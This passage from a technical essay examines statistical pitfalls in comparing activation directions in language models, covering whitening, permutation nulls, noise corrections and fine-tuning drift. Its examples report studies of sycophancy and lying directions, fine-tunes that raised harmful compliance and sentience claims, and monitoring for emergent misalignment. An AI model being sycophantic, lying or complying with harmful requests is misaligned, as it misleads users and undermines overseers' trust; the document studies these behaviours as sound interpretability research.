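| Zhu and colleagues, 3B | 2,048 | 600 | 0.7 to 8.1, plus 1,449 zeros |
| Zhu and colleagues, 7B | 3,584 | 600 | 2.1 to 11.9, plus 2,985 zeros |
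| Shang and colleagues | 500 | 10,000 | 0.60 to 1.50 |
| Ono and colleagues | 768 | 100,000 | 0.83 to 1.18 |

### Checking a whitened cosine

The quickest check is to vary the ridge over several orders of magnitude. Setting it as a fraction of each layer's average variance keeps its effect comparable across layers. As the ridge grows, the whitened cosine approaches the raw one, so the sweep also shows how one changes into the other. If the sign of the whitened cosine changes within a range of ridges that all seem reasonable, the data do not determine the sign.

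A researcher can use held-out activations to check whether a ridge is too small. The researcher estimates the covariance from half of the reference texts, whitens the activations from the other half, and measures their variance along several directions, including the ones being compared. These variances should be close to 1. With a ridge of 0.001, a direction that has almost no variance in the first half but a true variance of 0.1 would have a whitened variance of about 100. The reference texts should be of the same kind as the texts used to extract the directions, but separate from them, and the activations should come from the same position.

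Collecting more samples addresses the cause of the problem and takes little compute. Zhu and colleagues spent about half an hour of GPU time collecting activations and measuring movement, compared with about 120 hours of training. A researcher can keep doubling the sample until the cosine stops changing, which will probably take several times as many activations as there are dimensions.

Shang and colleagues reduced the activations to their leading principal components, which avoids the ridge but requires choosing how many components to keep. In their comparisons, average similarity between language models was 0.84 with 20 or 100 components and 0.73 with 500. Between image models, it fell from 0.69 with 20 components to 0.45 with 500. After whitening, the five-hundredth component counts as much as the first, even if it is mostly noise.

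### The dispute over whitening

A perfect estimate of Σ would still leave open whether whitening gives the right geometry. The best argument for it is that the whitened cosine does not depend on the coordinate system. If an invertible matrix *A* transforms every activation, *u* becomes *Au* and Σ becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, and the new dot product is

$$(Au)^\top(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(Av)=u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v.$$

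The raw cosine between two directions stays the same when the space is rotated but can change when some axes are stretched more than others. Shang and colleagues argue that training constrains a model's outputs but not its internal coordinates, so a raw cosine reflects the arbitrary scale of the axes as well as the angle between two concepts.

They present whitening as an approximation to the causal inner product, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2023. It measures angles so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, are perpendicular. Park and colleagues compute the covariance from the model's output vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary, rather than from activations. Qwen2.5-3B has 151,936 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so there are enough vectors for the covariance to have full rank. But that covariance describes the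 space in which the model chooses its next token, and the middle layers may have a different geometry.

Shang and colleagues illustrate their case with synthetic two-dimensional data, in which each point should be the sum of contributions from two concepts. In one version the second concept is missing, yet an additive model still explains 99.1% of the raw variance because the first concept varies so much more. After whitening, it explains 56.4%, which is a better measure of whether the data represent both concepts. But when comparing two directions, giving a noisy dimension equal weight can hide real agreement in the other dimension.

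Raw geometry is also less arbitrary than the argument implies. Most current language models divide each activation by its unwhitened length before passing it to a layer, so stretching the space would change what the layer receives. Models fine-tuned from the same base inherit its coordinates, so there is much less need for a measure that works under any transformation.

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, rules out a simpler correction. Jeong extracted vectors for 21 emotions from each of twelve models, computed the cosine between every pair of vectors within each model, and correlated the results between models. In the base version of Gemma-3 1B, activations for unrelated sentences had a mean cosine of 0.997, and the model's emotion cosines correlated with those of every other model at only about 0.2.

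Jeong tried to adjust for this by subtracting a baseline from each model's cosines and dividing by their spread. This cannot work, because shifting a set of numbers and rescaling it by a positive factor changes neither its rank correlation nor its ordinary correlation with another set. The proof applies only to adjustments made after the cosines are computed, so it does not rule out whitening, which changes the vectors beforehand. Jeong mentions such corrections as a possible extension but does not test them.

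Jeong recommends reporting raw results and treating models with a mean cosine above about 0.95 as unreliable. That threshold may be too crude, because Gemma's instruction-tuned version had a mean cosine of 0.982, yet its emotion geometry still correlated with those of the five other model families at 0.53 to 0.63.

Ono and colleagues applied whitening to the vectors and compared results on word-association tests, which measure, for example, whether flowers have higher cosines with pleasant words than insects do. They ran ten tests on each of seven models. Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance after whitening, 10 gained it, and 48 stayed significant or non-significant as before. In GPT-2, the effect size for the association of musical instruments with pleasantness, compared with weapons, went from −0.87 to +1.05.

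Mean cosine poorly predicted which models would change. RoBERTa, with a mean cosine of 0.954, changed status on one test, while word2vec, at 0.059, changed on three. Ono and colleagues also subtracted the mean vector as part of whitening. Taking a difference of means already cancels that vector, so their results may overstate how much whitening would change a difference-of-means direction.

They consider the whitened results more reliable, partly because whitened cosines often agree better with human judgements of similarity. For GPT-2, whitening raised the correlation with ratings of word pairs from 0.26 to 0.62. The results were mixed for models whose vectors were already spread more evenly. GloVe improved on all three sets of ratings, but word2vec and two models trained to separate sentences gained little or got worse. For one of those two, a version of BERT, the correlation on sentence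 pairs fell from 0.84 to 0.79.

Agreement with human associations does not consistently favour whitening. Their other argument is that people reliably associate flowers with pleasantness and weapons with unpleasantness, so a model that lacks these associations before whitening probably has a distorted geometry. But the race tests are also based on well-established findings about people, and 8 of the 12 effects that disappeared were in those tests.

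Ono and colleagues recommend publishing raw and whitened results together. For the reasoning and safety directions, this would show whether the cosine was already negative before whitening, as it must be for the claim about movement away from refusal to hold.

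## Sycophancy and lying directions: what cosine would chance produce?

A researcher can also leave a cosine uncorrected for dominant dimensions and measure how large it would be by chance in the same model. Pandey (2026) did this in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* for a lying direction and a sycophancy direction, where sycophancy means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The cosines between the two directions ranged from 0.44 to 0.73 across six models. All are at least 28 standard deviations above zero if the standard deviation is taken to be 1/√*d*, the usual value for random directions in *d* dimensions. But when Pandey shuffled the labels and recomputed the cosine, the 95th percentile was between 0.30 and 0.50, depending on the model.

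### Two directions for a wrong claim

Each direction is a difference of means at the last token of the prompt, computed from 200 pairs of prompts. In the sycophancy prompts, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. The sycophancy direction is the mean for wrong answers minus the mean for correct ones. The lying prompts ask whether a statement is true or false, and the lying direction is the mean for false statements minus the mean for true ones. The model has not yet replied at the last token of the prompt, so both directions represent a claim being wrong rather than the act of agreeing or lying. The two tasks use different trivia questions, so their sampling errors should be unrelated.

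| Model | Cosine | 95th percentile of 500 shuffles | Margin | Standard deviations above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.728 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.519 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.664 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.593 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 2.2 |
| Phi-4 | 0.469 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.437 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 1.9 |

The last column is an estimate that assumes chance cosines are normally distributed around zero. On this measure, Qwen3-8B has the strongest result, although three models have higher cosines. In Llama-3.1-8B, chance would produce a cosine at least as high as the observed one about 3% of the time. All six results point the same way, but they are not independent because every model processed the same trivia questions.

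The raw cosine was also a poor predictor of whether one direction could be used in place of the other. A probe trained on the sycophancy prompts separated false statements from true ones with an AUC of 0.85 in Qwen3-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the highest cosine.

Pandey treats the cosines as supporting evidence for the main claim, that both tasks rely on the same attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention. Zeroing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual questions went from 69% to 70%. The heads clearly help the model resist a mistaken user, but it evidently doesn't need them to judge facts.

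Dominance can also affect comparisons of heads, as one of Pandey's results shows. In Gemma-3-27B, the heads in layer 0 produce outputs about 100 times larger than those in other layers. They therefore rank among the most important heads in both tasks, and the overlap between the two rankings was 70 times the chance level. But the top heads' output vectors in the two tasks had a mean cosine of only 0.06. Pandey left this model out of the head analysis.

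### What a permutation test shuffles

Pandey says only that the labels were permuted, presumably at random between prompts while the activations stayed fixed. He or she does not specify whether this was done for one task or both, or whether labels could move only within a pair. If Pandey shuffled only the lying labels, the null distribution shows how often a direction computed from shuffled labels aligns with the real sycophancy direction. If Pandey shuffled both sets, it shows how often two directions computed from shuffled labels align with each other.

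*Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, which shuffles both sets of labels, gives the *p*-value as

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled cosines at least as high as the observed one}}{1+\text{number of shuffles}}.$$

With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible *p*-value is about 0.002. Pandey reports only the 95th percentile, so each *p*-value is below 0.05 by an unknown amount.

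The directions need to be recomputed after every shuffle, because a direction built from labels will separate those labels to some extent even if they are random. A test that keeps the direction fixed doesn't account for this. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) tested an axis that orders 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale. Shuffling the labels while keeping the axis fixed gave strong evidence for the ordering, but rebuilding the axis after each shuffle gave weaker evidence.

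A permutation test also cannot show what the labels have in common. If the wrong trivia answers tended to be longer or less familiar than the correct ones, both directions would reflect that difference, and shuffling would remove it along with any signal for falsehood. Pandey tested a third direction, for agreeing or disagreeing with contested opinions, and its cosines with the direction for factual correctness stayed below 0.14 in absolute value in five models, so not every contrast in these models produces a high cosine. But opinions have no wrong answers, so this comparison would not reveal a flaw in how the wrong trivia answers were written.

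### Why chance cosines are so large

Suppose that *u* and *v* are independent noise vectors with mean zero and covariance Σ. The mean square of their dot product is tr(Σ²), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each vector has a mean squared length of tr Σ. The mean square of the cosine is therefore approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}=\frac{1}{D},\qquad D=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)},$$

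and its standard deviation is about 1/√*D*. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026) derives such an effective dimension as the replacement for the number of coordinates when variances are unequal. It equals *d* if every direction has the same variance, and *r* if only *r* directions have any variance and they share it equally. Using more prompts shrinks both noise vectors but leaves the cosine between them just as variable, because *D* does not depend on the number of prompts.

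One dominant coordinate is enough to make *D* tiny. With 4,095 coordinates of variance 1 and one of variance 10,000,

$$D=\frac{14{,}095^2}{4{,}095+10{,}000^2}\approx 2,$$

so the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 instead of 0.016.

The approximation is rough when *D* is this small. It divides by the average squared length, but the squared length varies between draws with a standard deviation of √(2/*D*) times that average, or about 100% here. An exact calculation for normally distributed noise gives the cosine a standard deviation of about 0.49, still about 30 times the usual yardstick.

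According to *Axis Tour* (2024), the cosine approaches a normal distribution with variance 1/*d* if no single product of entries dominates the dot product, a condition that does not hold here.

If Pandey shuffled the labels in both tasks, the 95th percentiles imply standard deviations of about 0.18 to 0.30 and effective dimensions of about 11 to 30, compared with the models' 1,536 to 5,120 coordinates.

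Shuffling coordinates instead of labels would hide the effect of dominant dimensions. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) permutes the coordinates separately for each condition to test whether conditions share a coding direction. Applied to two directions, this procedure would usually move a large shared coordinate to different positions in the two vectors, so the null distribution would not include the similarity that coordinate causes. If the entries of each vector average zero, then however unequal they are, the standard deviation of the cosine over all possible shuffles is exactly 1/√(*d* − 1), which is essentially the usual baseline for random directions.

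### A steering study that used the simple yardstick

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared their cosines with 1/√*d*. They wanted models to acknowledge, in their written reasoning, a hint in the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer. For each of four kinds of hint, they computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation for responses that did not mention the hint from the mean for responses that did. For their models 1/√*d* is 0.016 to 0.020, so they treated any cosine beyond ±0.05 as more than three standard deviations from zero.

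All six pairs of directions in Gemma-3 12B pass this threshold. Three have cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, which Nguyen and colleagues interpret as alignment. They describe the other three, with cosines of −0.13 to −0.20, as unaligned, although by their own measure these are 8 to 12 standard deviations from zero. They decline to interpret a cosine of −0.84 for one pair in Gemma-3 4B. A threshold that nearly every pair passes is little help in deciding which cosines are meaningful. Shuffling the labels on the responses would have given a more realistic threshold. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses the same rule for text embeddings, with a cutoff of 0.108 in 768 dimensions.

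The cosines did not predict the effect of steering either. In Qwen-3.5 9B, directions from different sets of questions had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but Nguyen and colleagues found no reliable overall effect from adding them. In Gemma-3 12B, the directions from two sets of questions had a cosine of 0.04, but adding the first direction made the model acknowledge more hints on the second set.

They also built directions from templated responses and compared them at a single layer. In Gemma-3 4B, these directions had a mean cosine of 0.88 across the four hints, although steering had almost no effect on that model. The shared template may well have produced much of the similarity.

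### Null directions that keep part of the signal

A null that preserves more of the data's structure usually gives higher chance values. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.698 between the six leading directions of variation in different model families. Shuffling the words gave a chance overlap of 0.025. Randomising only the direction of each word's displacement, while keeping its size, gave a chance overlap of 0.636, so only 9% of the observed overlap was above chance.

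*SteerCheck* compares three kinds of null for a direction that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. This direction is the average difference in activations between paired contrasting examples. The first null uses random directions in the whole space, the second uses random directions within the span of the top eight principal directions, and the third, the sign-randomised null, reverses each pair's difference with probability one half before averaging. The researchers scaled every direction to disturb predictions on neutral text equally, then measured how far each one shifted the model's preference between two answers. The observed direction had an effect of 4.23.

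| Null directions | Standard deviation of cosine with observed direction | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat the observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole space | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Top eight principal directions | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The middle row also lets us estimate how much of the observed direction lies in the eight-dimensional span. If the span contains a share *s* of the direction's squared length, the direction's cosines with random directions in the span have standard deviation √(*s*/8). The row's value of 0.338 implies that *s* is about 0.91, so that much of the direction's squared length lies in eight of the model's 5,120 dimensions.

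Sign-randomised directions resemble the observed one because each pair's difference already points partly along the average. Random signs rarely cancel exactly, so some of that component remains. The rest of the vector shrinks too, so the remainder can still be a large share of it. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair *i* and *u* is the observed direction scaled to length 1, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

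$$A=\frac{\text{root mean square of } d_i\cdot u}{\text{root mean square of } \lVert d_i\rVert}.$$

The number of pairs also cancels here, so collecting more pairs doesn't help. For this direction *A* is 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Over 21 combinations of behaviour, layer and Qwen model, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. It is higher when the pairs agree more closely, so the null resembles a behaviour more when that behaviour is more consistent.

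The sign-randomised draws' resemblance to the observed direction makes the test harder to pass. Within this family, a direction's effect had a rank correlation of 0.94 with its cosine to the observed direction. The four draws whose effects exceeded the observed one were all close copies of that direction, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. They gave a *p*-value of 0.0156, above the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance. *SteerCheck* explains that the test's validity depends on whether the two members of each pair would be interchangeable if there were no effect, so the resemblance does not make the test invalid. But it does mean that failing the test is weak evidence that a direction has no special effect.

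The same leakage may have raised Pandey's chance levels. Suppose the true sycophancy and lying directions have a cosine of 0.7, *A* is 0.6 for both, and Pandey swapped labels within pairs in both tasks. The leftover signal alone would then give chance cosines a standard deviation of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.25, which is well within the range implied by the results. Shuffling labels freely among all the prompts in a task would usually leak less signal, but still some. So the high chance levels could come from dominant dimensions, the shared signal, or both. The more they come from the signal, the more the test understates the evidence for similarity.

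A researcher can find the cosine that chance would produce by subtracting each class's mean before shuffling, which removes the signal and leaves only the noise. Another option is to give half the pairs a positive sign and half a negative sign, as *SteerCheck* does in a separate experiment, so that the average difference cancels exactly. However, this is no longer an exact permutation test, because the real labelling gives every pair the same sign and so is not one of the balanced arrangements.

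### Shuffling labels in several fine-tunes

When a researcher extracts directions from several fine-tunes using the same texts, each shuffle has to be the same in every model. Independent shuffles would leave out the sampling error the models share, so chance cosines would look too small.

If the labels are shuffled the same way for every model, fine-tunes that have barely moved from their base will give cosines near 1 for almost any labels, for the same reason that Varshney's quantised copy closely matched the original. The test then shows whether the models' directions are more similar for the behaviour than for an arbitrary division of the same texts. Tsatsos's 35 regroupings of the safety prompts were a small version of this test.

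### The upper limit and the correction for noise

Sampling error also limits how high a cosine can go, so a cosine of 0.6 between two behaviours may be close to the maximum. Kuli measured this limit for the emotion directions in Moshi by building each direction twice, once from five speakers and once from the other five. The cosine between the two anger directions was 0.65, and the cosine between anger and surprise was 0.60. The cosine between the two happiness directions was 0.60, and the cosine between happiness and surprise was 0.59. For these emotions, changing the emotion lowered the cosine only slightly more than changing the speakers did. But the cosine between the two sadness directions was 0.58 higher than the cosine between sadness and the closest other emotion.

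If the errors in the estimates are unrelated to one another and to the true directions, a simple correction recovers the true cosine. Let $R_u$ and $R_v$ be the split-half agreements, meaning the cosines between two estimates of *u* and between two estimates of *v*. Then

$$\cos_{\text{true}}\approx\frac{\cos(u,v)}{\sqrt{R_u R_v}}.$$

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the equivalent result for correlations. Kuli's figures imply that separate estimates of the surprise direction have a cosine of 0.61 to 0.65 with each other, so the corrected cosine between anger and surprise is 0.92 to 0.95. The true directions would then be only about 20° apart.

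All three cosines must come from samples of the same size. With all ten speakers, Kuli found a cosine of 0.69 between anger and happiness. The agreements between directions built from half the speakers were 0.65 and 0.60. Dividing 0.69 by √(0.65 × 0.60) gives 1.10, which is impossible because a cosine can't exceed 1. The result is too high because directions built from half the speakers contain about twice as much noise as those built from all ten. Replacing each agreement *R* with 2*R*/(1 + *R*) adjusts for this and gives 0.90. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) doesn't make this adjustment in a similar calculation for attention heads, so it treats the corrected value as a diagnostic rather than an estimate.

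The adjustment cannot correct errors caused by shared noise. The 0.90 may still be too high, because the anger and happiness directions share their speakers and neutral recordings. Noise shared between the split halves makes the corrected cosines too low, because it inflates the split-half agreements. If Kuli had divided the recordings at random, both halves would have included all ten speakers, and the quirks of those speakers would have counted as agreement. Researchers therefore need to split the data by whatever they want the result to generalise over, such as speakers, topics or prompt templates.

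The correction is also unstable when agreement is low, because it divides by a small and uncertain number. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* calls an effect unresolvable if its split-half reliability is below 0.3, and warns against then taking a small correlation to mean no association. *Measured or Real?* (2026) simulated a similar correction, starting with 50 items and true reliabilities of 0.2. In a sizeable share of its low-reliability runs, the product of the two estimated reliabilities was zero or negative, so the correction had no usable value.

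A permutation test can check whether a cosine is below the limit without dividing by anything. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* pools the data from two languages, splits it at random into groups of the original sizes, and computes a direction from each group. Repeating this gives the cosines to expect if the two languages shared a direction. An observed cosine below nearly all of these indicates a real difference between the languages.

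Pandey does not report split-half agreement for the sycophancy and lying directions, so the cosine of 0.44 between them in Llama-3.1-8B is hard to interpret. If each direction's halves agreed at 0.95, the corrected cosine would be 0.45, and the two directions would be clearly different. If the halves agreed at only 0.3, the corrected cosine would be 0.95, and the directions would be nearly identical.

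Split-half agreement would also help explain why Pandey's probes give a lower cosine than the differences of means. The weights of the sycophancy and lying probes had a cosine of only about 0.1, which Pandey attributes to features specific to each task. Another possible reason is that probes discount high-variance directions, and the differences of means may be similar mostly along those directions. Noise in the probe weights may also keep their cosine low. Training two probes on separate halves of the same task's prompts would test this, because a high cosine between their weights would rule out noise as the explanation.

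## Twenty-four trait fine-tunes that all moved the same way

Model-difference directions have no labels, so shuffling labels cannot reveal fine-tuning drift in them. In an appendix, Hunter and colleagues describe a case where the drift was large. They fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each towards a different trait, such as cooperation or acquiring resources. Every pair of the resulting directions had a positive cosine, even when the two traits were supposed to be opposites.

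### The 276 cosines

Each direction is the average change in layer-31 activations from the base model to the fine-tuned model, over the same 50 neutral prompts. The 24 directions form 276 pairs, whose cosines are all positive, from 0.09 to 0.84. Hunter and colleagues attribute this mostly to a drift axis, the average of the directions, which makes up 52% of each direction's length. They found consistent results at layers 18 and 27.

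The supposedly opposite pairs had cosines in the middle of the range. When Hunter and colleagues projected out the drift axis, these pairs were still no more opposed than random pairs (*p* = 0.68). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the opposites came from a factor analysis of the models' behaviour. The analysis plausibly paired caring about humans with acquiring resources, but less plausibly paired honesty and humility with utilitarian ethics, and self-preservation with effort. Neutral prompts may also bring out little of a model's trait, in which case the trait would contribute little to the direction.

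### How much of the cosine comes from drift

The formula for a shared component applies here too. The drift holds 0.52² of each direction's squared length, so with ρ as the cosine between the remainders,

$$\cos(u,v)=0.52^2+(1-0.52^2)\,\rho\approx 0.27+0.73\,\rho.$$

Two fine-tunes that share only drift would therefore have a cosine of about 0.27. That is 17 times the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

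The cosine is negative only if ρ is below −0.37, so two traits can be moderately opposed in the activations and still have a positive cosine. If every direction had 52% of its norm along the axis, the lowest cosine, 0.09, would correspond to ρ = −0.25, and the highest, 0.84, to ρ = 0.78. An average amount of drift therefore can't explain the highest cosines, so those fine-tunes either drifted more than the others or had something else in common.

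The calculation takes "norm" literally. If 52% were the share of squared length, drift would contribute 0.52 to the cosine instead of 0.27. The average of the 276 cosines would show which reading is right. If the axis is the mean of *k* unit vectors, and the share of each vector's norm along it averages *a*, the average cosine is

$$\bar c=\frac{k a^2-1}{k-1},$$

which gives about 0.24 for the literal reading and, if the shares are all similar, about 0.50 for the other. Hunter and colleagues state only the range. The formula subtracts 1 in the numerator because each direction is part of the average that defines the axis. Even 24 unrelated directions would have about 20% of their norm along their own mean.

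### What the drift could be

An axis that appears in fine-tunes for 24 different traits can't be specific to any one of them, but shared drift can still affect behaviour. Hunter and colleagues later averaged the side effects of training the chat model Qwen3.5-9B on many traits. The model tended to claim sentience more, comply with more harmful requests and show less concern for the user. Across traits, these changes had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the chat model and its own base model, which suggests that fine-tuning partly undid the chat training. Undoing chat training can't explain the 24 directions, because those models started from a base model. They may instead have drifted towards the style of the answers they were trained on.

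In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give evidence that training data leaves such a trace. They subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, then averaged the differences. When they added this average to the fine-tuned model's activations, it wrote text resembling its training data. A language model given these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% when it lacked them but could ask ten times as many questions. The average shift on unrelated text can therefore reflect the topic and format of the training data, and fine-tunes on similar data would share that part of the shift.

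Hunter and colleagues do not test which coordinates account for the drift. Either a single entry of 0.52 or 4,096 entries of about 0.008 would contribute 0.27 to the cosine. A dominant coordinate is plausible, because model-difference directions keep any change that fine-tuning makes to a massive activation. The agreement between layers doesn't settle the question, since massive activations persist through most of the network. Deleting the largest coordinates from all 24 directions and recomputing the cosines would show whether a few coordinates are responsible.

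### Why a shared comparison set gives a cosine near 0.5

Each of the 24 directions is a fine-tuned model's activations minus the same base-model activations. Sharing this baseline does little harm here because the fine-tuned and base models process the same prompts, so most of the variation between prompts cancels. It is a more serious problem when a researcher compares several behaviours with one neutral set, as Kuli did for emotions.

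Suppose that the behaviours make no difference to the activations. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the mean activations for two behaviours and *r* the mean for the neutral set, all measured from their common expected value. If the three are independent, with expected squared length *T*, the dot product of the two directions is

$$(x_1-r)\cdot(x_2-r)=x_1\cdot x_2-x_1\cdot r-r\cdot x_2+r\cdot r.$$

The first three terms average zero, and the last averages *T*. Each direction has an expected squared length of 2*T*, because the errors in $x_i$ and *r* add. The expected cosine is therefore about

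$$\frac{T}{2T}=\frac12.$$

This approximation is good when the noise is spread over many dimensions. In a single dimension, the cosine is −1 if *r* falls between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which happens a third of the time, and 1 otherwise, so it averages 1/3. Dominant dimensions therefore lower the average somewhat but make individual cosines much more variable.

With *n* texts for each behaviour and *m* neutral texts, the same argument gives an expected cosine of *n*/(*n* + *m*). A neutral set nine times as large as each behaviour set reduces this to 0.1. But collecting more neutral texts reduces only sampling error. If the neutral texts are also shorter or plainer than all the others, that difference remains in every direction.

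### Moral concepts and their neutral twins

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested how much the comparison set matters by training probes in one base model, OLMo-2 1B, to detect six kinds of moral content, including harm, fairness and loyalty. Each moral sentence had a neutral twin of similar length, structure and topic. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, both with twins and with one shared set of 40 neutral statements.

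| Concepts | Comparison sentences | Mean cosine between probe weights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | One shared neutral set | 0.53 |
| Non-moral | Matched twins | 0.013 |
| Moral | Matched twins | 0.26 |

The same kinds of concept therefore had a mean cosine of 0.53 or almost zero, depending on the comparison sentences. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the 0.53 to a general contrast between marked and neutral text. Shared sampling error is another possible cause, and the experiment doesn't separate the two, because using twins gave each concept its own comparison sentences and also matched them more closely. Giving each concept its own unmatched neutral set would remove the shared error but keep the general contrast.

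The 0.26 for moral concepts can't come from a shared neutral set, so it is better evidence that the concepts have something in common. The experiment had no matched set of emotional but non-moral concepts, so, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, they could share emotional charge rather than morality.

Noise may also have made the 0.26 too low. To check stability, Reblitz-Richardson resampled each concept's 32 training pairs with replacement, retrained the probe, and looked for a mean cosine above 0.8 with the original direction. This threshold is lenient, because a difference of means that was pure noise would score about 0.71. If a difference of means scored 0.8, directions from two fresh samples of the same size would have a cosine of only about 0.44. Dividing 0.26 by 0.44 to correct for this noise gives about 0.6. This is only a rough guide to how large the correction could be, because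 probe weights may behave differently.

A replication with published moral vignettes again used a shared comparison set, subtracting the same neutral average from the average of five vignettes for each kind of moral content. In OLMo-2 7B, the mean cosine ranged from 0.42 to 0.62 across layers. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the high values to the small sample, but error in the vignette averages would lower the cosines. Only error in the neutral average, or a systematic difference between the neutral texts and the vignettes, would raise them.

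### Fine-tunes for opposite behaviours

Fine-tunes have an equivalent of the neutral twin. A researcher can train one copy of the model towards a behaviour and another away from it, using the same questions and the same writer for the answers. If *s* is the drift and *b* the effect of the behaviour, the two model-difference directions are ideally

$$\delta_+=s+b,\qquad \delta_-=s-b.$$

Half their difference is *b*, and half their sum is *s*. If *s* and *b* are perpendicular, the cosine between the two directions is

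$$\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2-\lVert b\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

The cosine between the directions of two fine-tunes with exactly opposite behaviours is positive whenever the drift is longer than the behavioural part. A high cosine between such a pair is therefore strong evidence of drift. To compare two behaviours, the researcher would use the half-differences, provided that each pair of fine-tunes has its own random errors.

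Fine-tuning rarely raises and lowers a trait equally well. Hunter and colleagues excluded 10 of the 72 fine-tuning runs in their main experiments because the target trait had hardly changed. In Qwen3.5-9B, the excluded runs included ones targeting agreeableness and caring about the user, perhaps because the chat model already scored highly on both. A direction from a failed run would be mostly drift, so researchers first have to confirm that each fine-tune changed the behaviour.

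They also trained models towards the low end of seven traits, but report only how those models behaved. Comparing directions from the high and low versions of one trait would have tested opposition better than comparing pairs chosen by factor analysis.

### Control fine-tunes on benign data

When an opposite behaviour is hard to define, a researcher can train a control on the same prompts with answers that lack the behaviour. This control gives an estimate of how far the model would have moved without learning the behaviour. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), training on matched harmful and harmless answers moved models along the same main axis. Harmless training moved Llama 72% as far as harmful training did, and Qwen 65% as far, but misaligned answers stayed below 0.5% for every harmless fine-tune.

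Using a control also changes the apparent size of a behavioural effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 79% after fine-tuning on harmless data (the control), and 62% after fine-tuning on harmful data. Harmful training lowered refusals by 25 points compared with the original model and by 17 compared with the control, although the 8-point difference between the original and the control is within the noise.

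Hunter and colleagues also trained controls, three for each of three models, on data designed to elicit "nothing in particular". They measured the controls' behaviour but not their activations. Changes in the controls' behaviour correlated at only 0.46 with the average side effects of trait training, and were often much smaller. In Qwen3.5-9B, claims of sentience rose by 0.15 on a standardised scale in the controls, compared with an average of 0.72 after training on other traits. The average over trait fine-tunes evidently includes more than the general effect of fine-tuning. It may include features common to trait training, such as unusually opinionated answers, which these controls would not remove.

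The control data should therefore match the behavioural data in topic, format and writer as well as size. Minder and colleagues instead suggest mixing unrelated text into the training data. This removed most of the readable trace in their models, but the models sometimes learned the intended facts less well.

### Subtracting drift estimated from separate models

A researcher can average the directions of several control fine-tunes and subtract that average from each behavioural direction. This assumes that every model drifted by the same amount. Projecting out the average direction instead allows the amount to vary, but also removes any part of the behaviour that lies along it.

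The control average is itself a shared comparison set. If it comes from *m* control fine-tunes, and these vary from run to run as much as the behavioural ones do, subtracting it gives otherwise unrelated directions an expected cosine of

$$\frac{1/m}{1+1/m}=\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

One control gives a cosine of 0.5, three give 0.25 and nine give 0.1. With three controls, the correction could therefore replace a cosine of 0.27 caused by drift with one of 0.25 caused by error in the drift estimate. The effect is smaller if the controls vary less than the behavioural fine-tunes. Using different controls for the two directions avoids the effect, because the errors in the two drift estimates are then independent.

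### Why the group's own mean is a poor substitute

With no controls available, the obvious alternative is to subtract the mean of the behavioural directions themselves. But the resulting vectors $w_1,\dots,w_k$ must sum to zero, so

$$0=\Bigl\lVert\sum_i w_i\Bigr\rVert^2=\sum_i\lVert w_i\rVert^2+\sum_{i\ne j}w_i\cdot w_j.$$

If all *k* vectors have length *L* and their average pairwise cosine is $\bar c$, this becomes $0=kL^2+k(k-1)L^2\bar c$, which gives

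$$\bar c=-\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

Subtracting the mean from a set of directions leaves vectors that sum to zero, and so does projecting out the mean direction, as Hunter and colleagues did. This makes the average cosine negative whether or not the behaviours are related. Two directions always end up opposite, with a cosine of −1, and three have an average cosine of −0.5. For the 24 directions that Hunter and colleagues studied, the average is only −0.04, and they compared opposite pairs with random pairs from the same set, so this barely affects their test.

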